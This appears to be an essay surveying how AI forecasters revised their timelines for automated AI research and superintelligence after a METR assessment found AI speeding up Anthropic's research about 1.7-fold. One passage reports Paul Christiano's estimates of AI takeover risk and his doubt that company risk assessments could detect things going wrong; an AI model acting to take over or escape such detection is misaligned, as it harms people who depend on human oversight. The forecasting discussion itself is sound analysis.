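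Growth like that probably can't last. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. But 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold growth a year, well above the tripling at which the test's result changes. OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly rose in October and November. Revenue is also an uncertain guide to research, because it depends on prices, competitors and how much computing power a company can spare for customers.

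Yudkowsky's expectation that rules and slow institutions would keep AI from changing the economy much looks right so far. He also said that mediocre self-improving systems might precede excellent ones by as little as an hour. But AI has been helping to speed up Anthropic's research for months, so at least one earlier development has lasted long enough to measure.

### The revisions of November 2026

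In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because its forecasters now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

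The forecasts then began to move earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added coding speed-ups and company revenue as indicators, but moved their dates only slightly earlier.

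METR's assessment changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was by itself making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

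Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff estimates of their own labour uplift gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. If they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moves later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the histories they had kept. These methods don't independently confirm one another, since most start from METR's figures or other data about Anthropic.

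Christiano's forecast also changed a great deal. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He said the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he saw a 50% chance of disaster if developers pressed ahead as fast as possible. Christiano also doubted that the companies' risk assessments were mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong.

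That forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's output test. World output has not doubled in the last four years and will not double in the next year. If superintelligence arrived within a year, the takeoff would count as slow only if several more years passed before output doubled in a single year. His one-third chance for the coming year is already about as large as the chance he gave in 2021 to a fast takeoff at any time.

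Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In 2025 he also thought that if AI fully automated AI research before 2028, the most likely route would be a large breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. The earlier development he expected was therefore different from the one METR reported. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

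### Those who moved less

Davidson was also surprised. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he describes becoming much more inclined to expect full automation soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. The reported capability gains had produced much more research labour than he expected. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace can't test that. He thought it "could still go either way".

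Expectations have changed a lot since Davidson made his estimates in 2023. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. If that roughly corresponds to Davidson's 20% mark, his estimates imply a 10% chance of full automation by the summer of 2027 and a 30% chance by the summer of 2029. Lifland and colleagues now think something close to full automation is more likely than not in 2027.

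*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI labour. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would by itself raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

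Tadepalli also calculated that if AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to have the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3 times, and an overall speed-up of about 1.1 times. The question leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the total effect of AI is larger. Still, 1.3 is so far below 7 that either the two companies differ greatly or some of the self-reports are badly wrong.

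A separate objection is that automating AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Tadepalli points out that people with long forecasts often expect progress to stall once AI research is automated, because AI would need data from other fields. METR's assessment is not relevant to this objection. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his middle estimate for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence.

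Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of acceleration, which METR's estimate contradicts. But in November he added that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models could reliably do had grown far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. If that gap is widening, it counts against an explosion. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would make progress look slower than it was.

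In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the question is worth arguing about and suggests it may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. He also cites an economic analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Smith has a point, because Davidson notes that full automation would make progress much faster even if it did not keep accelerating. The question still matters for anyone planning to wait for a warning sign, since research that runs several times faster at a steady pace leaves much more time to respond than research that keeps speeding up.

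### What the surprise implies

A single measurement can reasonably move a forecast by years. Suppose that in August someone gave 90% to a model of AI progress like Kokotajlo's, with a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and 10% to a faster model with a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, they should give the faster model

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.53

or 53%. This assumes that the measurement is right.

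The surprise also shows that earlier signs, some of them public, had not persuaded these forecasters. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI was speeding up the company's work and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025. The AI Futures Project published its nearly unchanged forecast two days after Anthropic's August risk report, which acknowledged a significant speed-up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what people had expected METR to find.

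The public had not seen the earlier statements verified. An outside evaluator's judgment made those statements more credible, so it was new evidence even for people who had read them all.

People may also have seen the sign but misread its cause. In November 2026, a post in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argued that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 was visible in the public Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic might simply have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the present acceleration. The public can't judge between the two explanations while the best evidence remains redacted.

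The forecasters may have been less wrong than they think. METR's staff said they would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up was only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI sped up progress by 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had predicted.
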